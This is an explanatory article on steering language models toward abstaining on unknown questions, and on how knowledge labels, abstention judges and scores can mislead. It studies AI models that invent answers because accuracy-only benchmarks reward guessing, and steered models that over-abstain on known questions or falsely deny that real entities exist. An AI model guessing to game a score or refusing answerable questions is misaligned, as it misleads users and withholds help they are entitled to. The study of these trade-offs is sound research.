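# Accuracy–abstention trade-offs when steering language models to refuse unknown questions

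## What does it mean to steer a model toward refusing, and what is traded away?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, a researcher adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activations, the intermediate values from which it computes the next word. Depending on the vector, the model may produce more affectionate text or respond more often that it does not know. The second use could reduce hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, because many of them occur when a model has no correct answer to a question and gives one anyway.

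Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, use a convenient pair of questions. When was the basketball player LeBron James born? And when was the player Wilson Brown born? James is real and famous. Wilson Brown does not exist. A model can answer either question or abstain, so there are four outcomes:

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Known question** (LeBron James) | A correct answer | A correct answer lost |
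| **Unknown question** (Wilson Brown) | An error, typically an invented date | An error avoided |

A question is "known" if the unedited model answers it correctly under a stated test, and "unknown" if the model gets it wrong. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) counts a response as abstaining if it gives no substantive answer because it expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines, or rejects the premise. A reply that no such player exists would therefore count. The table leaves out cases where an edit damages the model enough that it answers a known question wrongly.

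Even without steering, models decline some questions they cannot answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The researchers traced this to a circuit that produces a "not enough information" reply by default, and to an internal feature for familiar names that suppresses the circuit. When they activated that feature for the Batkin question, the model quite consistently answered that he plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if a name is familiar enough to activate the feature but the model has no facts about the person. Half-familiar real people are therefore harder cases than invented ones.

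### The residual stream and directions in it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector for each token. The vector passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something from it (and, through a mechanism called attention, from the vectors of earlier tokens), and adds the result back in:

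$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on steering several layers together, $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is that layer's computation. The vector $h_l$ is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the lower layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

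The residual stream does no processing of its own. Layers pass information through it, and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A vector added at layer 15 therefore becomes part of the input to every later layer, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens, so a single edit can be enough to change the output.

A direction is a vector $d$, usually scaled to length one, that serves as an axis in this space. The dot product $x \cdot d$, called the projection, measures how far an activation $x$ lies along that axis. Most steering work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness correspond to directions, so that a larger projection means more of the concept. These directions generally don't match single entries of the activation vector, because models appear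 to encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so each entry mixes several concepts. Researchers therefore need a method for finding useful directions, and those studying abstention mostly use one of two.

The simpler way is to subtract. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes the basic version: run the model on two contrasting prompts, one about love and one about hate for example, and take the difference between the activations. With many prompts on each side, the difference of the two averages does the same job with less noise. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, did this for missing knowledge with 64 pairs of questions. Each pair shares a template and differs only in the name, as in "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" against the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, which is not a real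 novel. If $D^+$ is the set of questions about fictional things and $D^-$ the set about real ones, then

$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{q \in D^+} x(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{q \in D^-} x(q), \qquad d = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

where $x(q)$ is the residual-stream vector at the last token of question $q$, at some chosen layer.

The method's weakness is that subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the unanswerable questions are longer or about more obscure topics, the direction will partly represent length or obscurity. Itai and colleagues compared a direction built from their matched pairs with one built from two unrelated datasets, and the unmatched direction had consistently smaller effects on abstention.

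The other way uses a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. An encoder maps the stream to a long list of values, and a decoder rebuilds the stream from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, but training penalises non-zero entries, so only a few are active on any given token. Each entry is called a latent. Its activation value is its number in $z$ for the current token, and its direction is the vector that the decoder adds in proportion to that number. With luck, each latent corresponds to one recognisable concept.

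The autoencoder is trained without labels for what the model knows. Researchers use labels only afterwards, to pick a latent from the dictionary. Ferrando and colleagues ran a model on names it could and could not recall facts about, and kept the latents whose activation rates differed most between the two groups. Their top latent for unknown entities is active on the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men* and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while a different latent is active on the real titles.

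### Adding a direction and removing one

Given a direction, the steering update is

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

$\alpha$ controls the sign and strength of the steering. If $d$ points toward abstention, a positive $\alpha$ promotes abstention and a negative one suppresses it. When $d$ has length one, the projection onto $d$ changes by exactly $\alpha$, whatever the question. Adding a multiple of a latent's direction amounts to changing that latent's value, because the decoder's reconstruction is a weighted sum of such directions.

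Researchers choose $\alpha$ by trial and error, and its raw value means little outside one model and layer. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, Ferrando and colleagues chose values between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector they were editing. Che and Li reproduced this kind of steering and found that it pushes the latent past every value it took on their unedited inputs. For Qwen3-4B, another small open-weight model, Itai and colleagues settled on a magnitude of 16, which changed abstention the most while rarely causing broken output, such as the same token repeated over and over. They often saw such output when they edited the early layers. Researchers also have to choose which layer and which tokens to edit. Ferrando and colleagues edited the last token of the name and the closing tokens of the prompt.

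Ablation is the opposite operation. Instead of adding a fixed amount, it removes whatever the activation already has along $d$:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

(again with $d$ of length one). There is no $\alpha$ to tune, and the projection afterwards is zero for every input. The same edit can go into the weights permanently: subtract the component along $d$ from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and no layer can write in that direction again. A third edit, which Che and Li use heavily, sets the projection to a chosen value $q^*$:

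$$x \leftarrow x + (q^* - x \cdot d)\,d$$

Ablation is the case $q^* = 0$.

Steering and ablation are easy to confuse, but they affect the difference between questions in different ways. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the projection on an "unknown" direction is 2 for the LeBron James question and 6 for the Wilson Brown question. Steering with $\alpha = 10$ adds the same amount to both, regardless of whether the model knows the answer. The projections become 12 and 16, which are both much further toward "unknown" but still 4 apart. Ablation sets both projections to 0, which removes whatever this direction contributed to telling the two players apart at that point in the network. Later layers are not linear and may respond unevenly to the shifted values, so this arithmetic alone cannot predict what the model will finally do.

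### Lacking knowledge and declining harm

A model may use nearly the same words to decline to say where Wilson Brown was born and to decline to explain how to break into a house, but the reasons are very different. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for any refusal to provide an answer, and sorts the research by whether it concerns the query, the model or human values. Itai and colleagues turn these categories into a list of causes. The query may be ambiguous (which film called *Casino Royale*?), the model may lack the knowledge, or the request may be harmful. The trade-off described below concerns abstention in the narrower sense, where the model lacks the knowledge. Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour because the model may know the full answer.

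Refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety partly overlap inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched prompts. A template might ask for someone's phone number, with a fictional target in one version, a real, sensitive one in another, and an innocuous control for each. They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each type of refusal and measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layer where the directions were most similar, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. That is a large overlap for vectors with thousands of entries, since two random directions would have a cosine close to 0. These are the highest values from any layer, though, and each direction also had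 a component that the other lacked.

Itai and colleagues found that steering along the direction for one cause of abstention also changed abstention for the others. Steering a model to admit ignorance more often may therefore also make it refuse more requests on safety grounds, and a simple count of refusals would not distinguish the two.

### The trade

The main alternative to steering is refusal-aware fine-tuning, in which developers train the model's weights on examples that pair questions outside its knowledge with an admission of ignorance. Son and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models this way before giving them safety training.

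Whatever the method, each extra abstention replaces an answer that would have been either right or wrong. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and answers all 100, its accuracy is 60%. If an edit then makes it abstain on 20 of the unknown questions, it gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 75%. If the 20 abstentions are instead spread proportionally across known and unknown questions, the model loses 12 right answers and avoids 8 wrong ones. It then gets 48 of 80 right, so it answers fewer questions with the same 60% accuracy.

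Giving up some correct answers can still be sensible. If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, and an answer has probability $p$ of being right, withholding it is better than giving it whenever $(1-p)\,c > p$. This means withholding answers that are less than 50% likely to be right at $c = 1$, and less than 90% likely at $c = 9$. But the rule only helps if the model abstains on the answers with low $p$.

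Steering a model toward refusing may remove about as many correct answers as wrong ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from its least to its most confident setting raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Over the 500 test questions, moving from the most to the least confident setting therefore loses about 150 correct answers and avoids about 147 wrong ones.

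The central question about all of these experiments is whether steering makes a model decline the questions it should or just makes it decline more questions of any kind. The abstention rate on unknown questions can't settle this alone. When Che and Li steered Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity latent, abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33% to 79%. Abstaining was the right response to those questions, but a model that had started declining most questions of any kind could produce the same number. Ferrando and colleagues show the same latent making the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

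## How do researchers decide what a model knows and when it has declined?

To sort replies into the four outcomes, researchers have to label each question by whether the model knows the answer and whether it abstained. They can't observe either directly, so they have to choose a test for knowledge and a rule for detecting abstention. Depending on these choices, the same steered model can appear to abstain selectively or indiscriminately.

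### Four tests of knowledge

| Test | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-level labels | The model gets at least two facts about the person, film, city or song right | It gets every fact wrong |
| Repeated sampling | It usually answers this exact question correctly | It usually or always answers it wrongly |
| Fictional substitution | The question names a real thing | The same question names a fictional thing |
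| Invented names | The question is about something real | The question is about something made up, often with a name that sounds made up |

Ferrando and colleagues labeled whole entities as known or unknown. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". For a film, they could check the director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast; for a city, they could check the country, population, elevation and coordinates. They compared the completions with Wikidata using fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling. They discarded an entity if the model got exactly one fact right.

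These labels describe an entity, but the experiment then asks for a single fact. Suppose a model knows a film's director and release date but not its running time. It would be right to decline a question about the running time, but because the film is labeled as known, the score would count this as an over-abstention. Lucky guesses are also a problem, since a model can often guess a city's country from its name alone. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they wanted a reasonable separation of entities, not a perfect one.

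Whether a model gets a fact right can depend on how the question is worded. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B about 500 entities, using a common name and a less common one for each, as in "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is *BFP4F*?" Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Labels made with one model may also be wrong for another. Ferrando and colleagues used the base model, which completes text, to label entities as known or unknown, and then steered the chat version, which answers questions. The chat version may fail on some entities labelled known and succeed on some labelled unknown.

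Repeated sampling tests whether a model knows the fact being asked about, not just the entity, because the model attempts the actual question several times. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), a paper on training the effect of steering into a model's weights, uses ten attempts. It labels a question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. A question with four to six right answers gets neither label.

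One attempt is not enough to tell whether a model knows a fact, because its answers vary. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) attributes this variation to the worked examples that precede the question and to the random sampling models often use to pick words. Its scheme, SliCK, has four grades. A fact is highly known if the model's top-choice answer is right regardless of the examples, and maybe known if that answer is right with only some of them. It is weakly known if only random sampling ever produces the right answer, and unknown if the model never produces it.

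Other papers have adapted SliCK with different cut-offs. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), a question is highly known if at least 85% of sampled answers are right, weakly known if some but fewer than 30% are, and unknown only if none are. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reserves "highly known" for facts the model gets right under every prompt, and uses "maybe known" for any other fact it gets right at least once. Neither paper is about steering, but they show how much the definitions vary. A question that a model gets right 20% of the time would typically be unknown in the CASAL paper, weakly known in *When to Trust Context* and maybe known in the LoRA paper.

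Ten attempts is also a small sample. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has about a 17% chance (176/1024) of getting seven or more right, and the same chance of getting seven or more wrong. So about a third of such questions would still get a firm label.

Itai and colleagues used fictional substitution, so they didn't need the model's answers to make their labels. Another language model, Kimi-K3, made the matched pairs from an existing dataset and checked that no fictional name belonged to anything notable in the real world. Of 1,000 pairs, 767 passed this check and some simpler ones. The "unknown" label is about as reliable as such a label can be, since a question about a nonexistent novel, for example, has no right answer.

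Itai and colleagues' "known" label is much weaker, because their procedure does not check whether Qwen3-4B, the model they steered, can answer the real questions. Suppose it can answer 64 of the 128 real questions in their test set, and steering makes it abstain on 32 of the other 64. The over-abstention rate would be 25%, even though the model declined none of the questions it knew.

It's also unclear how well fictional entities represent ordinary ignorance. In a footnote, the SliCK researchers say they considered made-up facts and worried that these might behave differently from real ones. The choice of invented names may matter too. For *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions with obviously invented names ("What is the capital of Karvistan?") and 30 with more plausible ones ("Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?"). Without steering, Gemma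 2 2B declined 40% of the first set and 13% of the second.

On a separate set of 100 questions, the length of the name's starting vector alone distinguished fake names from real ones with 83% accuracy. That vector exists before the first layer runs, so part of what looks like the model recognizing its own ignorance could be a reaction to rare strings of letters. Galeone and colleagues reply that the model's internal activations also separate obscure real entities from common ones. This is decent evidence that spelling doesn't explain the whole effect, though obscure names are usually rarer in text too.

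They also included ten real places and things with odd names, such as Vanuatu. The unedited model answered six of these correctly and refused none. Refusing any of the other four would not have replaced a correct answer, but it would still have counted as a false positive because the question was about something real.

### The discarded middle

Researchers can reasonably discard the intermediate cases when looking for a direction, because a sharper contrast gives a cleaner vector. But evaluating the result on the same filtered set causes problems.

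In a made-up example, a model answers 100 ordinary questions. It is reliably right on 40, reliably wrong on 20 and unsure on the other 40. Before any edit, its single answer to each unsure question is right for 20 and wrong for 20. An edit then makes it abstain on 10% of the reliably right questions, 80% of the reliably wrong ones and half of the unsure ones. Within the unsure group, it is equally likely to abstain whether its unedited answer was right or wrong.

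| Questions in the test | Abstentions on known questions | Abstentions on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle discarded | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All 100 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |

The edit is the same in both rows, but including the middle questions narrows the gap between the two abstention rates from 70 points to 42 and lowers the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong from 80% to 65%. The size of this effect depends on how common the middle questions are and what the edit does to them, so a study that drops them before testing can't show how large it is.

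*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* reports accuracy above 77% on known questions and a hallucination rate below 8% on unknown ones. At the seven-of-ten cut-off, neither figure covers questions that the model answered correctly four to six times out of ten, where deciding whether to abstain is hardest.

### Spotting an abstention

The easiest method is to search each reply for stock phrases. Ferrando and colleagues listed common refusals, such as "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information", and counted a reply as a refusal if it matched one. Anyone can rerun a rule like this, but steering changes how a model writes, so the rule may stop working.

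Che and Li scored the same replies with the string rule and with a language model acting as judge. On the 400 unsteered replies, the string rule counted 130 abstentions and the judge 132. On the 400 steered replies, the string rule counted 369 and the judge 316. Steering therefore appeared to raise the abstention rate by 60 percentage points under the string rule and 46 under the judge. Comparing the two methods only on unsteered replies would not have revealed this gap. One likely cause is replies that open with a stock apology and then answer anyway.

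Their judge was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. It received the question, a reference answer and the reply, but not whether the model had been steered. To validate the judge, two people labelled 574 replies, also without knowing whether the model had been steered. The judge's balanced accuracy for abstention was 0.94 (95% interval 0.92 to 0.96). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true abstentions that the judge identifies and the share of other replies that it correctly labels as non-abstentions. The two people agreed on 89% of the labels in a finer, six-category scheme.

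That is a good result, but 0.94 may be somewhat too high because Che and Li developed the judge's instructions partly on those same 574 replies. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should decline, separated the two steps more cleanly, using half of its 300 labelled replies to improve the judge and keeping the other half for the final test. Itai and colleagues took their judging prompt from this benchmark but used it with a newer judge model and on steered text, so the original validation only partly applies to their work.

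If the judge were right 94% of the time on both abstentions and other replies, a true rise in the abstention rate from 33% to 79% would be measured as a rise from about 35% to 76%. Judging errors therefore shrink the measured effect a little when their rate is the same before and after steering. They can inflate it if they become more common after steering, as seems to have happened with the string rule.

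Other validations suggest that judges tend to overcount abstentions. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether models carrying out tasks stop when they should, the judge disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 4 of 200 replies, and it alone counted those four as abstentions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and a human disagreed on 16 of 100 replies, 10 of which the judge wrongly counted as abstentions. The paper calls this bias acceptable because it doesn't favour any particular model. In a steering experiment, however, it could favour the steered condition if steering produces more of the ambiguous replies that judges mislabel.

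### Hedges, denials and broken text

Some replies are hard to classify, even for a careful human, because they admit uncertainty but still give an answer, such as "I'm not certain, but I think he was born in 1984." Che and Li's instructions give priority to the answer, so this reply would not count as an abstention. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* similarly marks a correct answer as correct when the model adds that it would have to double-check. A search for the phrase "I'm not certain" would instead count the 1984 reply as an abstention. Annotators for *AbstentionBench* had a separate label for partial abstention, which at least records these cases separately.

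Length limits also make it harder to tell whether a model has declined. In some experiments, Che and Li stopped generation after 32 tokens, and a reply that begins with a long apology may not reach its answer by then.

The judge is instructed to ignore factual correctness, so it counts a reply that rejects the question's premise as an abstention even when the rejection is false. A model that says there is no such player as LeBron James is counted as abstaining, just like one that correctly says there is no such player as Wilson Brown. Of the 316 abstentions that Che and Li counted after steering, 116 expressed uncertainty, 79 claimed inability, 16 were plain refusals and 105 rejected the entity or the premise. The entities all came from Wikidata, so they presumably exist. About a third of the apparently good abstentions may therefore have replaced an invented fact with a false denial.

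Steering too strongly can also produce text that isn't a reply at all, such as the "Paris Paris Paris" that Galeone and colleagues got from Gemma and the "TokTokTok" they got from Llama. Che and Li put malformed output in an "other" category, which does not count as abstention. But if a study then treats every reply that isn't an abstention as an answer, malformed output raises coverage. It could even raise accuracy, because a string search for the right answer would accept "Paris Paris Paris" as the capital of France. A judge that labels gibberish as a failure to answer would instead lower coverage and make a broken model look cautious.

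Itai and colleagues flag any setting in which more than 10% of replies collapsed, and they exclude the early layers from their analysis. This catches the worst cases, but a setting with 9% collapsed replies is not flagged, and their judge checks only for abstention, not for whether the text is correct or fluent.

### What a study should disclose

A study should report which version of the model produced the knowledge labels, the prompt, the number of attempts at each question, and the rule for matching answers. It should also report how abstentions during labelling were handled. If they count as wrong answers, the "unknown" set will include questions that the model could have answered but declined. A study that uses real and fictional entities should report the unedited model's accuracy on the real ones. A study that discards questions between "known" and "unknown" should report how many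 there were and, preferably, the results on them.

For the abstention label, a study should at minimum report the full phrase list or judging prompt, the output limit, and how it treated hedges, false denials and collapsed text. Human validation should use replies that the researchers did not use to write the prompt, and should report the judge's two error rates separately for steered and unsteered replies, since overall accuracy can hide a shift between them. Raw replies help a great deal, and Che and Li provide theirs together with the judge's outputs. A study that doesn't release raw replies can instead print the number of correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and collapsed replies for known, middle and unknown questions, before and after the edit. Readers who disagree with how the researchers grouped the replies can use those 24 numbers to redo the scores.

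## Which scores are reported, and what does each one hide?

After sorting the replies, researchers usually summarize the counts as a few percentages. The same models can rank in opposite orders depending on the percentage, as a made-up example shows.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers all 1,000 questions, 600 correctly and 400 wrongly, so 600 are known and 400 unknown. Three policies each withhold some of these answers and leave the rest unchanged. Policy A withholds 300 at random. Policy B also withholds 300, of which 240 are wrong. Policy C answers only 50 questions.

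| | Right answers ($R$) | Wrong answers ($W$) | Known questions declined ($D_K$) | Unknown questions declined ($D_U$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 420 | 280 | 180 | 120 |
| Policy B | 540 | 160 | 60 | 240 |
| Policy C | 49 | 1 | 551 | 399 |

Every common score is a ratio of these counts, with $N$ standing for all 1,000 questions:

| Score | Formula | A | B | C | Best |
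|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $(R+W)/N$ | 70% | 70% | 5% | A and B |
| Selective accuracy | $R/(R+W)$ | 60% | 77.1% | 98% | C |
| Risk | $W/(R+W)$ | 40% | 22.9% | 2% | C |
| Correct-abstention rate (abstention recall) | $D_U/(D_U+W)$ | 30% | 60% | 99.8% | C |
| Over-abstention rate | $D_K/(D_K+R)$ | 30% | 10% | 91.8% | B |
| Rejection precision (abstention precision) | $D_U/(D_U+D_K)$ | 40% | 80% | 42% | B |
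| Abstention F1 | $2D_U/(2D_U+D_K+W)$ | 34.3% | 68.6% | 59.1% | B |
| Overall accuracy | $R/N$ | 42% | 54% | 4.9% | B |
| Hallucination rate | $W/N$ | 28% | 16% | 0.1% | C |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | $(R-W)/N$ | 14 points | 38 points | 4.8 points | B |

Policy C has the best selective accuracy, risk, correct-abstention rate and hallucination rate. Reporting only those four scores could make it look nearly perfect, although it declines 551 of the 600 questions it could have answered. Its 98% selective accuracy is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to nearly 100%, and a second wrong answer would have lowered the score to 96%.

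Random withholding leaves selective accuracy unchanged, as in the earlier 100-question example, but it lowers policy A's hallucination rate from 40% to 28%, which looks like progress. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that random withholding lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision.

Papers also use the term "hallucination rate" with different denominators. Policy B gives wrong answers to 16% of all questions, which is 23% of the questions it answers and 40% of the unknown ones. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* reports the rate over unknown questions, so it isn't comparable with a rate over all questions in a test.

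The difference between policy B's and policy C's rejection precision mostly reflects how much each policy abstains. C withholds 950 answers, but only 400 wrong ones exist, so no policy with 5% coverage could score above 42.1%. C's 42% is therefore almost the best possible choice of which 50 questions to answer, even though random withholding would score 40%. At B's 70% coverage the maximum is 100%, so its score of 80% leaves room for improvement.

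If an edit only withholds answers, three numbers are enough to reconstruct both tables: accuracy before the edit, coverage and selective accuracy. For policy B these are 60%, 70% and 77.1%. The reconstruction fails if steering also changes the remaining answers, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A fall in selective accuracy might then come from poor choices about which answers to withhold or from right answers becoming wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects in their analysis of risk.

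### Precision, recall and F1

*AbstentionBench* borrows its scores from the evaluation of search engines and classifiers. Each question carries a label stating whether abstention is appropriate. Recall is the share of should-abstain questions on which the model abstained, precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

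Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classifies whether each reply abstains, with 88% accuracy on a manually labelled sample. The same model, with a different prompt, then grades the replies that did answer, wherever the dataset supplies a correct answer.

In the 1,000-question example, abstention recall equals the correct-abstention rate and abstention precision equals rejection precision, but only because the example uses the model's own knowledge as the label. *AbstentionBench* instead labels questions by whether they are answerable in principle. If a model declines to name the commander in an obscure but well-documented battle, and would have answered incorrectly, the abstention raises rejection precision but lowers abstention precision as *AbstentionBench* computes it.

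The benchmark's headline score is recall. The researchers also measured precision to account for over-abstention, but focused on recall because models generally scored high on precision. That choice is sensible for unedited models, which usually err by answering too much, but not for steering experiments, which push models toward abstaining and so make over-abstention the main concern. Itai and colleagues report the benchmark's recall, which they call "abstention rate", alongside the over-abstention rate.

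A fall in recall is also ambiguous. *AbstentionBench* reports that two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. Recall would fall if a model became more willing to answer questions of every kind, or if it became worse at recognizing which ones to decline. Accuracy does not resolve the ambiguity, because its relationship to recall varied with the type of question. Across models, higher accuracy went with higher recall on mathematics problems that lacked necessary information, but with lower recall on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training.

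Precision depends heavily on the proportion of unknown questions in the test. Policy A abstains at random, so its precision is 40% here, where 40% of the questions are unknown, and would be 90% on a test where 90% were unknown. Che and Li measured abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities, where precision is uninformative because every abstention counts as appropriate.

F1 is meant to prevent a model from ranking first on recall alone, and it does put policy B first. But a model that declined all 1,000 questions would have a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 57%, far above policy A and not very far below B. If half of the questions were unknown, total refusal would score 67%. F1 does not count correct answers, so it does not reflect that the model has become useless.

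Other composites avoid that failure. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) steers a model that answers questions about images and summarises the balance between answering and abstaining as a harmonic mean. If such a score combines the share of known questions that a model answers with the share of unknown questions that it declines, policy A gets 42%, B gets 72% and C gets 15%, while total refusal and never abstaining both get zero. But random abstention also raises this score. A policy that declines each question with probability $w$ scores $2w(1-w)$, so a model that never abstains could go from 0% to 50% by declining on a coin flip. A gain over an unedited model that rarely abstains is therefore weak evidence that the steered model can tell known questions from unknown ones. *Dr. No* also compares steering with methods that withhold low-confidence answers, and beating those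 is a much harder test.

### The price of an abstention

Any single score over all the questions has to give an abstention some value relative to a right answer and a wrong one. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $v$. With $D = D_K + D_U$ abstentions, the average score is

$$\frac{R + vD}{N}$$

Overall accuracy is the case $v = 0$, where declining is as bad as being wrong. The hallucination rate corresponds to $v = 1$, since $1 - W/N = (R + D)/N$, so that declining is as good as being right. Accuracy minus hallucination rate falls exactly in the middle, because substituting $W = N - R - D$ gives

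$$\frac{R - W}{N} = 2\cdot\frac{R + \tfrac{1}{2}D}{N} - 1$$

which ranks policies in the same order as $v = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Zhang and colleagues find that studies of training models to abstain typically report one such score, or selective accuracy alone. Selective accuracy assigns no value to abstentions because it leaves them out, along with the coverage they cost.

Few of these prices match what an abstention is actually worth to a user. An alternative is to choose the price first. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake, where $t$ is the confidence a model should have before it answers. This is the earlier rule for withholding an answer, $(1-p)\,c > p$, with the harm of a mistake set to $c = t/(1-t)$. Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ reduces the rule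 to $p < t$, so answering pays only above confidence $t$. The scheme is also the formula with $v$ in another guise: giving $t$ points for an abstention and none for a mistake creates the same incentives. (For $t = 0.75$ the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Applied to the 1,000 questions, the total number of points is $R - W \cdot t/(1-t)$:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | No abstention | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
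|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 420 | 540 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 140 | 380 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −600 | −420 | 60 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3,000 | −2,100 | −900 | 40 |

Answering everything scores highest when mistakes carry no penalty. B scores highest once $t$ passes 0.2, because only 20% of the answers it withholds would have been right. In general, withholding a set of answers raises the score if the share that would have been right is below $t$, that is, if rejection precision is above $1-t$. C overtakes B just above $t = 0.75$, and at $t = 0.9$ even a model that declined every question would outscore B.

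Policy A is never the best option, but at $t = 0.75$ it beats the unedited model by 180 points. Withholding 30% of the answers at random multiplies the total by 0.7, which moves a negative total toward zero. So a penalty score can also reward indiscriminate abstention whenever the unedited model's accuracy is below $t$. For accuracy minus hallucination rate, this happens with any model that gets fewer than half of its answers right, which is common for small open-weight models on hard factual tests. The easiest safeguard is to include a random policy with the same coverage in the comparison.

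### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues developed the penalty scheme as a remedy for the case $t = 0$, which they regard as a major reason why models still hallucinate. They prove that abstaining is never the best strategy when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Abstaining always earns 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and therefore a positive expected score. For example, a random birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing one scores better on average than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

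"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

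The version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |

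The last column is calculated from the first two. o4-mini has the higher overall accuracy, even though it makes nearly four times as many errors. On accuracy minus hallucination rate, o4-mini scores −56.2 points and GPT-5-mini −4.8. That gap by itself doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini abstains well, because o4-mini could halve its deficit by declining to answer a random half of the questions. The selective accuracies are better evidence, though they may also reflect differences in the two models' knowledge.

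In a second run, the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered an additional 62% or so of the test and gained about 6 percentage points of accuracy, so only around one in ten of the extra answers was right. That implies a rejection precision of roughly 90% for its abstentions in the first run, assuming the new instruction had little effect on the questions the model was already answering.

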